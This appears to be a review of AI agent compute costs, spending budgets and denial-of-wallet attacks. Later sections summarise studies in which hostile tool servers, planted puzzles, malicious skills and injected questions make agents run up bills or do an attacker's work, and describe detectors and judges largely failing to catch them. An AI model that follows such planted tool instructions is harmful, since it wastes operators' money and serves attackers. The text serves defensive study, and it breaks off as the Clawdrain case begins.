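# Costly but legitimate-looking workloads that exhaust an AI agent's compute budget, and how operators monitor and limit spending

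## How an AI agent spends money and what budgets limit it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs tests, reads the result, decides what to do next, and repeats this until it finishes or something stops it. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and go through documents. The operator (the person or organisation that deploys the agent) pays for every pass through the loop, because the model's provider charges for each call to the model.

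Operators therefore set budgets, which can run out for several reasons. An attacker who controls one of the agent's tools can keep feeding the agent plausible extra work. An agent may also keep retrying a broken tool, and some legitimate tasks take hundreds of steps. Individual steps often look normal in all three cases, so it is hard to limit spending without also stopping work that the operator wants.

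### What the operator pays for

Providers measure text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models, estimates that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Input tokens are the text that goes into the model, and output tokens, which cost more, are the text it writes. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, also a one-to-five ratio.

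These sums are tiny for a single question and answer. An agent costs more because the model retains nothing between calls, so the input for every turn (one model call and the tool call it leads to) must include the whole history again: the instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and all earlier tool results. The host, the operator's software that runs the loop, usually assembles and sends this history. Some providers store the conversation on their own servers, but *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that old tool results can enter later billable inputs either way.

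Tool results count as input, like any other text. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF is about 125,000. Declaring Anthropic's set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens before the agent opens a page.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers cannot see these reasoning tokens through the programming interface but pay for them as output. An answer on the company's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives an example in which 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer make about 3,300 output tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's price, that output costs 16.5 cents, of which the visible answer accounts for 1.5 cents.

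### Why cost outruns the number of turns

Suppose the starting prompt contains P tokens and each tool result adds T tokens. The first call then takes P tokens of input, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth P + (N−1)T. Added up, N turns take

N·P + T·N(N−1)/2

input tokens. Zhang and colleagues use this formula for agents that keep their full history. (It leaves out the model's own messages, which also go back in and make the total somewhat larger.) The second term grows with the square of N, so doubling the length of a long run, meaning the whole sequence of turns spent on one task, roughly quadruples its input.

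If P = 5,000 and T = 2,000, which are ordinary sizes by Anthropic's figures, ten turns take 140,000 input tokens and forty turns take 1,760,000, more than twelve times as many. Yet the last call of the forty-turn run, which is the largest, contains only 83,000 tokens, less than a tenth of what Opus 5.5 accepts at once.

Zhang and colleagues measure amplification by dividing the total input of a run by the input of its first call. The harmless forty-turn run scores 352 on that measure, so a three-digit factor alone is not evidence of an attack.

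Providers soften the growth with prompt caching. They keep the processed form of text that the model has already read, and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and, on most models, a tenth of the input price to read it back. On Opus 5.5 a read costs a twentieth. If every call in the example finds the earlier history in the cache, the input costs on Opus 5.5 work out like this:

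| Turns | Largest call (tokens) | Total input (tokens) | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 23,000 | 140,000 | $0.56 | $0.14 |
| 40 | 83,000 | 1,760,000 | $7.04 | $0.75 |
| 200 | 403,000 | 40,800,000 | $163.20 | $10.09 |

Caching cuts the cost of a forty-turn run by almost 90%. The cost of rereading earlier text still grows with the square of the number of turns, but it is a twentieth of what it would be without caching. It hardly matters in short runs, where storing new text costs more. From about fifty turns on, rereading costs more, and a 200-turn run with caching costs thirteen times as much as a 40-turn one.

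The discount is also easy to lose. If a test suite runs for longer than five minutes, the cached text expires and the next call has to store the whole history again. Near the end of the forty-turn run, storing it again costs about 40 cents, while a cache read would have cost less than 2 cents. Anthropic will store text for an hour instead, at twice the input price. Long prompts can also carry a surcharge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists doubled input and cache rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens, a size the example would reach at turn 135. Anthropic's current models have no such surcharge.

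Deleting old tool results would remove the squared term, but the agent often needs them. Zhang and colleagues tested deletion on twelve tasks that depended on earlier results, using models from two providers. The agents completed 2 of the 12 tasks with each provider when the history was deleted, compared with 10 and 11 when it was compressed.

### Which budgets exist, and who can enforce them

A per-turn budget limits a single model call. The host sets it, and the provider enforces it by ending the model's output at the limit. In OpenAI's interface, one setting limits the hidden reasoning and the visible answer together, as the forum thread *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens* explains. If the host sets no limit, only the model's own maximum applies. For GPT-6 Astra, that is 128,000 output tokens, which cost $6.40 at the standard rate. The host can also limit input by shortening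 a tool result before passing it to the model, and Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages accepts a maximum length for this purpose.

A per-turn budget does little to limit total spending. It has to allow a call of 83,000 tokens for the forty-turn run to finish, and it then allows that many on every turn, however many turns the agent takes. It also does not separate useful spending from waste, because a tool result of 2,000 tokens counts the same whether it is a test log the agent needs or padding from a hostile server.

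A run cap limits the total spent on one task. The host has to track that total because the provider ordinarily receives only separate calls, though a provider that also runs the loop, as in Anthropic's managed agents, can count by run. The model is badly placed to keep track. Zhang and colleagues observe that an agent picks its next tool by what looks useful for the task and does not see the cumulative cost unless the host supplies it. The host can refuse the next call but cannot recover the money spent on the last one. To stay within the cap, it has to calculate the most the next call could cost, from the prompt length and the output limit, and compare that with what remains.

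Budgets per user or per key cover many runs. A key is the credential the host sends the provider with each call, and an organisation can give each team or application its own. The provider or a gateway, a company server that all calls pass through, can then refuse calls from a key that has used up its share. A monthly budget is the coarsest of these limits because it covers a whole account or department. The provider, the gateway or the finance office may monitor it. If one runaway agent spends the whole budget early in the month, a strict monthly limit also stops every agent that did nothing unusual.

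Any of these can be a hard cap, which stops the work, or a soft limit, which triggers a warning or a request for approval. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends layering budgets per loop cycle, per task and per day, and gradually slowing calls as a budget runs low rather than shutting down abruptly. An operator can also monitor how fast the agent spends and raise an alert well before the money runs out.

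### Denial of wallet

Attacks that aim to run up a victim's bill are older than AI agents. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) studied them in serverless computing, where a cloud company runs a customer's code on demand and charges for the running time of each call. An ordinary denial-of-service attack sends a service so many requests that it fails. A serverless platform handles the extra requests by adding machines, and the customer pays for them. The paper defined denial of wallet as the deliberate, mass and continual triggering of serverless functions until the bill exhausts the victim's finances.

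They knew of no publicly recorded attack at the time, so they devote much of their paper to reasoning about what one would look like. In their most instructive case, a program they call a leech triggers a function for weeks or months, at a rate too low for a firewall to detect and with requests that look like those of normal customers. A young company mistakes the traffic for growth and borrows money to expand, and then the traffic stops. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) likewise attributes the difficulty of catching these attacks with conventional monitoring to the fact that the service often keeps performing normally.

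Zhang and colleagues apply the term to agents. A serverless attacker has to keep sending requests, but someone who controls a tool the agent already uses can return one long, plausible result that the operator pays for again on each later turn. The attacker needs no password or access to the operator's machines, and the task can stay the same.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers the problem as part of a broader risk in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The tenth entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, describes applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled model calls. Its seven examples include denial of wallet, service failures and the copying of models. OWASP's recommendations include request quotas, timeouts, monitoring for unusual consumption and limits on the number of actions.

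Request quotas suit agents poorly because they count every call as one request, regardless of its size. In the example, the fortieth call contains more than sixteen times as many tokens as the first. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Unrestricted Resource Consumption?* describes the same problem in web services generally, where a client can stay within its request limit while each request triggers resource-intensive work.

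OWASP (2026) moved Unbounded Consumption from tenth place to sixth in the new edition of its LLM Top 10, published in August 2026. The security company Invicti quotes from the new entry in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and attributes the rise to a shift in emphasis from service failure to the gap between what an attack costs the attacker and what it costs the victim. The entry now calls for token counting, spending caps, and circuit breakers, which automatically halt an agent once it crosses a threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP gave a somewhat different reason, the resources and money needed to deal with the problem. The ranking mostly reflects opinion, since, according to Invicti, a vote among practitioners carries three quarters of the weight and 7,714 recorded incidents carry the rest.

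### Limits that are too low or too high

An agent can exhaust its budget without being attacked. AWS names malfunction as a primary cause of cost failures, in the form of endless reasoning loops and storms of tool calls. Legitimate work that runs correctly can be just as expensive. On its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Anthropic advertises a model that works on ambiguous engineering problems for days and coordinates hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. If a thousand subordinate agents each made the cached forty-turn run in the table, the input alone would cost about $750.

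A spending threshold can therefore stop a legitimate task because it is expensive (a wrongful cut-off), or let an attack or malfunction continue spending. In the running example, a run cap of one million input tokens halts the forty-turn task after turn 29, when it has used 957,000 tokens and may have produced nothing useful. Raising the cap to two million lets the task finish, but also lets every faulty or hostile run spend up to two million tokens.

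An attacker can exploit a limit that is too low or too high. Kelly and colleagues warned that a hard limit on requests risks blocking real customers during a genuine surge, and that limits on scaling can turn denial of wallet back into denial of service, because an attacker can shut the victim down by reaching the limit. If the limit adjusts to recent traffic, an attacker can raise it by increasing the load slowly enough. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff for agents, whose tasks are interrupted if there is a budget and whose bills keep growing if there is none.

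AWS considers it a mistake to give agents unlimited spending authority or to set limits so tight that they fail to complete their tasks. A safe limit between these extremes depends on how much the cost of legitimate tasks varies, and for coding agents it varies a great deal.

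## Ordinary coding tasks and how widely their cost varies

Coding tasks are convenient for measuring what legitimate agent work costs, because a test suite can show whether the agent succeeded. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from software projects on GitHub, each with the project's code and tests. Every model attempted every task four times, for a total of 16,000 runs, with no attacker and no human help.

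### Differences between tasks and between reruns

The most token-intensive task used about 7 million more tokens than the least intensive one, averaged over models and runs. Token use also varied more between runs on the more intensive tasks.

Bai and colleagues report that when the same model repeated the same task four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, on average across 500 tasks. In the most extreme case, runs of the same task differed by up to 30 times. Such extremes must be rare, because with an average gap of two, at most 17 of the 500 tasks could show a thirtyfold gap, even if a model's cost never varied on the others.

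*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports what looks like a much smaller spread. The study ran one model, Kimi K3, on five tasks from the same benchmark. It tested twelve descriptions of each task at three levels of thinking effort (how much the model reasons), running each combination fifteen times. Reruns under identical conditions had a typical spread of 1.34 times.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. The 1.34 is a geometric standard deviation, which expresses the typical distance from the middle as a factor. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of runs cost between the middle cost divided by 1.34 and the middle cost multiplied by 1.34. Bai and colleagues instead compare the most expensive run with the least expensive. The highest and lowest of four draws from a bell curve are on average 2.06 standard deviations apart,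 and 1.34 to the power of 2.06 is about 1.8. Smékal's reruns would therefore differ by about 1.8 times on Bai and colleagues' measure, which is close to their twofold average.

The thirtyfold gap would practically never occur on Smékal's curve, so it needs another explanation, and failure is a likely one. Smékal's agents succeeded at least 98% of the time on four of the five tasks and 86% of the time on the fifth. The larger study included 100 tasks that all eight models failed, and the models generally used more tokens on these than on the 230 tasks that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues think agents keep exploring and retrying because they can't reliably recognise a hopeless task.

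Those eight models are all older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but somewhat newer models vary too. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks with six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that runs of the same task can differ by more than ten times. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times on the same code and warns that a 10% difference in token use on a single task may be noise.

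### Forecasting the cost before a run

An operator who could predict costs could give each task its own budget, but human judgement helps only a little with prediction. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each task. Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with token use and found a Kendall correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the rankings agree completely. Of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour, while 11.1% of the tasks rated over an hour used fewer than the average task rated under 15 minutes.

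The agents did not predict their own token use well either. Bai and colleagues let each one inspect the code with its usual tools, then asked for an estimate without letting it attempt the repair. The best correlation with actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. Every model's estimates were mostly too low, especially for input, where they stayed small even when actual use reached millions of tokens. A run cap based on such estimates would stop many legitimate tasks. Producing the estimates cost about a third as much as the task itself for Sonnet 4.5, more than twice as much for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2.

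Agents' cost estimates are still unreliable when they give a range instead of a single number. Ouyang and colleagues asked agents for ranges that should contain the true cost 90% of the time, but the ranges agents gave before the run contained it only 52.7% of the time. A statistical model that the researchers trained on past runs reached 82%, with ranges about twice as wide.

Cost depends partly on how people describe the task. Smékal wrote full specifications with separate sections for requirements, edge cases and acceptance scenarios (concrete cases that the finished program must handle), then cut them down to a short prose account of what the user needs. Spending rose by 29.7% on average, with a 90% interval from 5% to 59%. It rose on all five tasks, by between 13% and 115%, while the success rate did not measurably change. The spread between reruns stayed between 1.29 and 1.40 for every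 description, so fuller specifications can lower the bill but do not make it more predictable in proportion to its size.

Smékal got much better forecasts by running the task once. He used four tasks to estimate how cost changes with the description and the thinking effort, then ran the fifth task once, with the full specification and low effort, to find its general level of cost. This probe run cost eleven cents on average and cut the typical error in predicting the cost of the other settings from 161% to 36%. Ten probes cut it to 25%. Even after one probe, the forecast had to be multiplied by 1.9 to cover the true cost in 90% of settings.

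A probe is an attempt at the task, and on these five tasks an attempt nearly always succeeded, so a probe is of little use for a job that an operator needs done only once. It is more useful for recurring work, or when the operator wants to know how much a more expensive setting would cost.

Forecasts also improve once a run is under way. On coding tasks with GPT-5.4, Ouyang and colleagues' forecaster was off by an average of 144,000 tokens before the run and 80,000 when it updated the forecast after each model call. Across their tests, it did slightly worse on average than the best competing method before the run, but its error was 28% lower after calls had finished.

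### The long tail in everyday use

The benchmark's tasks are all single repairs, whereas developers give agents anything from a quick question to weeks of work on one project. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, between September 2025 and June 2026. A session can contain many requests from the user, all with the same growing history. At list prices, the costs were:

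| | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One request | $0.33 | $1.01 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| Whole session | $0.61 | $9.70 | $13.40 | $178 |

The mean cost of a session was 16 times the median because a few sessions were extremely expensive. The most expensive 1%, about 43 sessions at $178 or more each, made up at least 18% of the roughly $40,400 total. Costs varied much less between single requests, where the 99th percentile was 28 times the median, compared with about 290 times for sessions. Much of the spread in session costs therefore comes from people who keep giving new work to an agent that already has a long history. Operators can also set a cap on each request far closer to ordinary costs than a cap on each session.

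These were mostly researchers recording their own work, but a far larger sample has a similar distribution. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, from one week in June 2026. The median session had 15 model calls and lasted 4.2 minutes. At the 90th percentile, sessions had about 100 calls and lasted almost three hours, including the time users spent away from the agent.

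People who produce similar amounts of code also spend very different sums. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks and grouped the engineers' weeks by number of commits (recorded changes to the code). Within each group, the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th.

Some of that spending goes on work that leaves no commit. In a survey at the company, technical staff reported using the coding agents for research, planning, data analysis or other non-coding work in 89% of their answers. Some of the spending is waste, and wrong or low-quality output was the most common complaint about lost time. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a token count cannot separate useful work from waste, because a prototype that informs a design uses as many tokens as a useless one. Spending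 can also jump for everybody at once for an innocent reason, such as a new model release. Token use was about 45% higher for the same number of commits in weeks on a newly released model.

### Tasks that run for hours

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) measured agents on command-line tasks that took an average of 89 minutes each. The average cost was $10.80 per task, and the averages for individual models ranged from $3.60 to $26. The most expensive model, GPT-5.4, cost more than GPT-5.5 (about $21) because it took far more steps, 302 per task, yet its pass rate was much lower.

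The average cost rose to $48.40 in the benchmark's second version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026). GPT-6 Astra cost about $30,581 for the full set of 77 tasks, or nearly $400 a task, while Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 cost $285, or less than $4 a task. A budget that suits one model can therefore be about a hundred times too large or too small for another on the same tasks.

Later hours cost more because the agent sends a longer history with each step. The first, second and third hours took 18%, 31% and 51% of all spending, but produced 58%, 21% and 21% of the solved tasks. A success in the third hour cost about eight times as much as one in the first. An operator who stopped every run after two hours would save about half the money and lose about a fifth of the successes. Even in runs that never solved their task, scores for partial progress kept rising for hours.

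Larger projects cost even more. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through LoopsBench, a set of tasks that can require tens of thousands of lines of code, at up to $11,354. There is less evidence on work that lasts for days. The longest 1% of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected stayed open for more than 206 hours, but the agents spent most of that time waiting for a person.

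### Telling hard work from waste

With a tail this long, a high bill is weak evidence of abuse. An alarm at $178 per session would have gone off for one in a hundred of the developers' sessions. If attackers hit one session in a thousand and every attack cost more than that, about ten of every eleven alarms would still be false.

Expensive turns are no better as a sign that something is wrong. Bai and colleagues traced one ordinary repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its cost spiked when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote its final summary. The number of turns can mislead too. Smékal first capped runs at 60 turns, which cut off 112 of them. When Smékal repeated those runs with a limit of 120, 108 finished successfully. The cut-offs fell mostly on tasks with short descriptions, which take more turns.

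High spending is better evidence of waste than of abuse. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) found a negligible correlation between token cost and score in 1,755 trials. However, that comparison has only nine data points, one for each pairing of agent software and model.

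The more expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. For the costlier models, including Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, about half of all file actions were repeats, even on tasks that every model solved. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) describes another source of wasted tokens, in which agents kept revising their programs after seeing every test pass.

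Failing tools cause some of the repetition. Liu and colleagues found that 9% of user requests led to loops of failures and retries. These requests typically took 36 model calls, four times as many as the next-longest kind. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a twenty-operation task that grows to eighty operations through repeated failures. Four times as many turns can require up to sixteen times as much input.

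A host can therefore detect waste better by looking for repetition without progress than by looking only at the total. Ouyang and colleagues found that the number of recent calls without progress was among the most useful predictors of how much more a run would cost, nearly as useful as the size of the last input or the number of unfinished items in the agent's plan.

Progress is hard to define. Ouyang and colleagues count any edit, any test and any update to the agent's to-do list. By that definition, an agent that edits the same file over and over is always making progress, although repeated edits are one of the patterns Bai and colleagues found in expensive runs. Simply counting repeats would wrongly flag useful work, because a developer's agent has good reason to reopen a file it has just changed, and many of the retry loops in the Copilot data ended in a solution. A host can avoid both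 mistakes by counting only results it can check, such as a test that used to fail and now passes. Even then, a lack of progress does not identify the cause, which could be a confused model, a broken tool or a hostile server.

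## A tool server that multiplies the bill while the answer stays correct

A hostile tool server can make an agent do a great deal of extra work while its answer stays correct. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this extra work in *Beyond Max Tokens*. Their attacker controls one server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, but cannot alter the model, the host or the user's request. The attack starts only when the agent calls the tool for a legitimate reason. The server then withholds the real result and leads the agent through several long steps, which the agent treats as part of the job. At the end, the server returns exactly what the honest version would have returned.

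### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested six models on requests from two collections, ToolBench and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). They kept only requests that needed one tool and one user message, and dropped those the agent often answered without the tool. That left 261 requests and 105 tool servers from ToolBench, and 203 requests and 80 servers from BFCL. They built a simulated agent from an open-source framework and ran it on their own machines, with fixed placeholder results instead of live data. Each model call could produce at most 16,384 tokens.

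The averages for ToolBench were:

| Model | Output tokens, honest server | Output tokens, hostile server | Amplification factor | Success, honest server | Success, hostile server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100 | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483 | 90.8% | 81.2% |
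| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333 | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 90.4% | 84.3% |

Across both collections, the attack multiplied output tokens by between 66 and 658. Most of that range comes from differences in output without the attack, which varied from 87 to 1,298 tokens, while average output under attack varied only from about 57,000 to 90,000. The highest factor, 658, was for Mistral Large on BFCL, which wrote fewer tokens under attack than any other model on either collection but had needed only 87 without it. Readers can therefore tell little about the size of a loss from an amplification factor unless they also know the baseline.

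Llama-3.3-70B's success rate on ToolBench fell by only 1.9 percentage points, the smallest drop of the twelve. The average drop was about nine points, and the largest was 19, for Llama-DeepSeek-70B on BFCL. These figures probably overstate the damage to the answers, because the researchers counted a run under attack as a success only if the answer was right and the long procedure had taken place. Some of the runs counted as failures may have ended with a correct answer and a normal bill. Either way, an operator who checks only final answers would have little reason to look at the spending.

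Other users of the same machines would notice the attack sooner, because it slows their work. When the researchers ran an ordinary workload alongside it, that workload slowed by between 35% and 66%. The attack's long runs also take up the memory in which a server keeps text it has already processed, and peak use of that memory rose from less than 1% to between 35% and 74%. Energy use for Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench rose from 5.6 watt-hours to 3,159. An operator that runs its own models deals with these effects directly, whereas one that buys calls from a provider sees only the tokens.

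### Why a limit on each turn does not limit the run

A per-turn budget of M output tokens allows n·M tokens over n turns. In this experiment M was 16,384 and the attack took about six calls, so the limit permitted about 98,000 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B used 81,830 tokens, or about 13,600 per call. The highest average in the study, 90,298 tokens for Seed-32B on BFCL, was about 15,000 per call. A typical turn therefore stayed within the limit, and the host had no reason to refuse the next one.

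The operator could lower M, the limit on output tokens per turn. Honest runs averaged fewer than 1,300 output tokens in total, so a limit of 2,000 per turn would not have cut off most of them, and it would have capped six turns at 12,000 tokens. But an attacker can add turns, and 41 turns of 2,000 tokens reach the original total.

More turns also mean more rereading. If a run writes K tokens in n equal turns and keeps its full history, its calls reread

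K·(n−1)/2

tokens of the agent's own earlier output. For K = 81,830, that is about 205,000 tokens with six turns and 1.64 million with 41. Without caching, the stricter limit would leave the operator with a higher bill for the same attack.

Agents can go on much longer than they did in Zhou and colleagues' attack. Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026), in *OverServe*, studied business services whose customers pay a flat subscription while the service pays for the tokens. The attacker is a customer who also supplies a tool. The tool truthfully reports whether a background process has finished, and the agent may keep checking as long as other activity keeps the process from finishing. On one office task, Qwen3.8-27B made 200 calls instead of five in all three repetitions, and stopped only because it reached the 200-iteration limit. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped by itself after 26.

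In a separate comparison with a limit of 40 turns, Yu and colleagues found that the attack raised combined input and output tokens by a median of 8.7 times. All 24 runs passed the checks for the original task. A status check is short, accurate and among the most common things an agent does, so a per-turn budget of any size can't single it out.

An operator of a coding agent cannot make M very small, because an agent that writes a long file or reasons about a difficult bug needs thousands of tokens in one turn. The kind of call does not reveal the attack either. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026), a study of agents that outsiders put to work for themselves, argues that the security meaning of an action depends on where the task came from, who owns the resource and what the action is for. An operator cannot determine any of these from the size of a turn.

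A per-turn budget is more useful against an attack that stays within one turn. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted hard but harmless puzzles in web pages and documents that a model consulted while answering a question. The model solved the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then gave the user a normal answer. OpenAI's o1 went from 570 reasoning tokens to 7,150 on one set of questions, a 13-fold increase, and from 160 to 7,440 on another, a 46-fold increase. As in the tool-server experiment, the increases differ mainly because the starting counts differ. Accuracy did not fall on either set.

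Both totals are less than half of 16,384, so a limit of that size would not have interrupted the attack. It would have capped the loss at 16,384 tokens per answer, but not the total loss for a run of unknown length. However, a model that reaches a lower limit while reasoning may return an incomplete or empty answer that the operator still pays for.

Newer models were no more resistant. Under the same attack, Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, and the price per token had risen. Kumar and colleagues also tried the puzzles on coding agents, hiding them in program files, project descriptions and skills (packages of instructions that extend an agent). Hiding a puzzle in a skill raised average output from 2,657 tokens to 9,929 for OpenAI's Codex and from 2,495 to 10,545 for Claude Code. The agents' programs passed every test.

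### Where a run cap helps

A run cap closes the gap that n·M leaves. Zhou and colleagues tested caps on the tokens and tool calls in a run. The caps limited the worst-case loss, but the attack still succeeded with most models under tight limits because it adapted to use as much of the allowance as it could. Also, when a run reaches a cap, the operator learns only that the run was expensive.

That would be informative enough on these tasks. A cap of 10,000 output tokens is almost eight times the highest average without an attack and less than a fifth of the lowest average under attack. It would have cut the average loss by more than 80%, and any run that reached it would have been worth checking. The researchers report only averages, so a few runs without an attack might have reached it too. An attacker who knew the cap could stay below it and still make Mistral Large write about a hundred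 times what it normally needs on BFCL, but the sums would be small, since 10,000 output tokens cost 20 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's price.

Attacked and harmless runs are cleanly separated here because the agent answers one question with one tool, and that separation disappears for a coding agent. Comparing the two kinds of agent requires distinguishing output tokens from total tokens, because a coding agent's bill is mostly for input. Llama-3.3-70B's attacked run produced 81,830 output tokens and would have used about 205,000 input tokens as earlier text was resent over six turns, for a total of roughly 290,000. The harmless forty-turn run in the first section used 1.76 million input tokens, and the ordinary coding tasks that Bai and colleagues measured differed from one another by up to 7 million tokens.

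Comparing the runs in dollars leads to the same conclusion. At Opus 5.5's prices and without caching, the attacked run would cost about $2.45, compared with half a cent for the honest run's output. One in ten of the developers' requests that Zhu and colleagues recorded cost $2.44 or more. A cap on spending per run that let those requests finish would also let the attack finish.

An attacker who wants free computation rather than damage needs even less leeway. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeechHijack*, built a tool that slipped the attacker's own questions into its results. The agent answered them as part of its task, at the victim's expense, returned the answers when it next called the tool, and then finished the user's work. The questions came from a standard examination benchmark, and agents running on a DeepSeek model answered about 77% of them correctly, ten points below the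 model's normal accuracy.

Each stolen task used, on average, 18.6% as many tokens as an honest run. Honest runs averaged between 45,000 and 114,000 total tokens, depending on the model, on GAIA, a benchmark of research and browsing tasks. For two of the four models, runs with the malicious tool used fewer tokens on average than honest ones, because the interruption happened to send the agent down a shorter path. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran each task five times and found that the tokens used by one stolen task fit within the spread of the middle half of the runs. With browser tools, the tokens used by eight consecutive stolen tasks would have fit within that spread.

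Legitimate reruns of the same coding task commonly differ by a factor of two, so no cap on a single run can catch a theft that adds 18.6%. An increase of that size might show up in the average over hundreds of runs if nothing else changed in the meantime.

### Why reading the content does not help much

Operators who cannot identify an attack from the amount of spending might still identify it from the text. The first method Zhou and colleagues tried, a perplexity filter, did not catch this attack. The filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model and is good at catching the gibberish that some attacks contain. They set the threshold at the highest score of any honest tool's description. With three scoring models, the thresholds were between 39 and 94, while the attack's text scored between 11 and 15, well within the range of ordinary tool text.

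They then asked the models to monitor their own behaviour and abort if it looked suspicious, and ran two safety judges, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, on the full record of each run. Each of the three methods flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The judges are designed to detect dangerous or forbidden content, which a run that wastes money doesn't contain. The models treated the long steps as a requirement of the tool.

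The same monitors often flagged OverThink's puzzles, but in the original OverThink study, Kumar and colleagues report that three commercial and open-source guardrails flagged none of their puzzles. Placement probably explains the difference. In the tool-server study, the puzzle was in the user's request, where it was unrelated to the task, and the monitors could follow what the model did with it. In the original study, the puzzle was in a retrieved document, and the guardrails looked for attempts to make the model misbehave.

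Changing the text worked better than classifying it. When Kumar and colleagues had a model paraphrase retrieved documents before use, reasoning fell to between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal length, compared with about six times without a defence. Accuracy also fell, from 60% to between 40% and 50%. Paraphrasing would be harder to use against a tool server that leads the agent step by step, because the agent needs the exact wording of many tool results, such as file names and error messages.

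Operators can also inspect a tool before they install it. When Yu and colleagues tested tools from two earlier attacks, reviewers who read the source code caught all of them. But inspection fails when every part of the tool is legitimate. Four industry scanners and a language model used as a scanner flagged none of the 22 tools from the team's own attack, and the best of four research detectors flagged six.

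Scanners did no better with the tool that stole work. One gave a single warning, about the arithmetic symbols in a calculator's description. Another produced the same 13 findings for the malicious tool as for the original. Many tools also run on somebody else's server, where the operator cannot read the code.

A more promising approach is to ask whether the agent's work served the user's request. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave records of finished runs to a judge model and put the question in two ways:

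| Question to the judge | Attacks caught | Honest runs cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there evidence of a hidden attack through a tool? | 60.7% | 95.1% |
| Did the agent do unnecessary work? | 99.8% | 19.1% |

The second question flags nearly everything, including four in five honest runs. Honest agents also do plenty of unnecessary work, such as the repeated file actions that Bai and colleagues found.

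The first question is usable only if attacks are common, because if one run in a thousand is hostile, it produces about 80 false alarms for every correct one. Its success also depended heavily on the agent. Using this question, one judge setup caught 96% of attacks on an agent with a simple structure but 39% on one that divides its work among several subordinate agents, whose longer records made the attack harder to spot.

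A judge that reads the records of finished runs can't save money on those runs, but it could help the operator identify which tool to remove. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the course of a run with a baseline of normal behaviour for the same kind of task. They did not build such a defence, and it would probably suit narrow, repetitive tasks best, because ordinary coding runs vary widely.

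### The attack in a working assistant

In the simulation, the agent could use only the hostile tool. Real agents have other tools, and Dong, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tested what difference that makes. They installed a malicious skill in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. OpenClaw's public registry holds more than 5,700 third-party skills, and users can install one with a single command. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro with real billing, and its task was to fetch the latest BBC headline.

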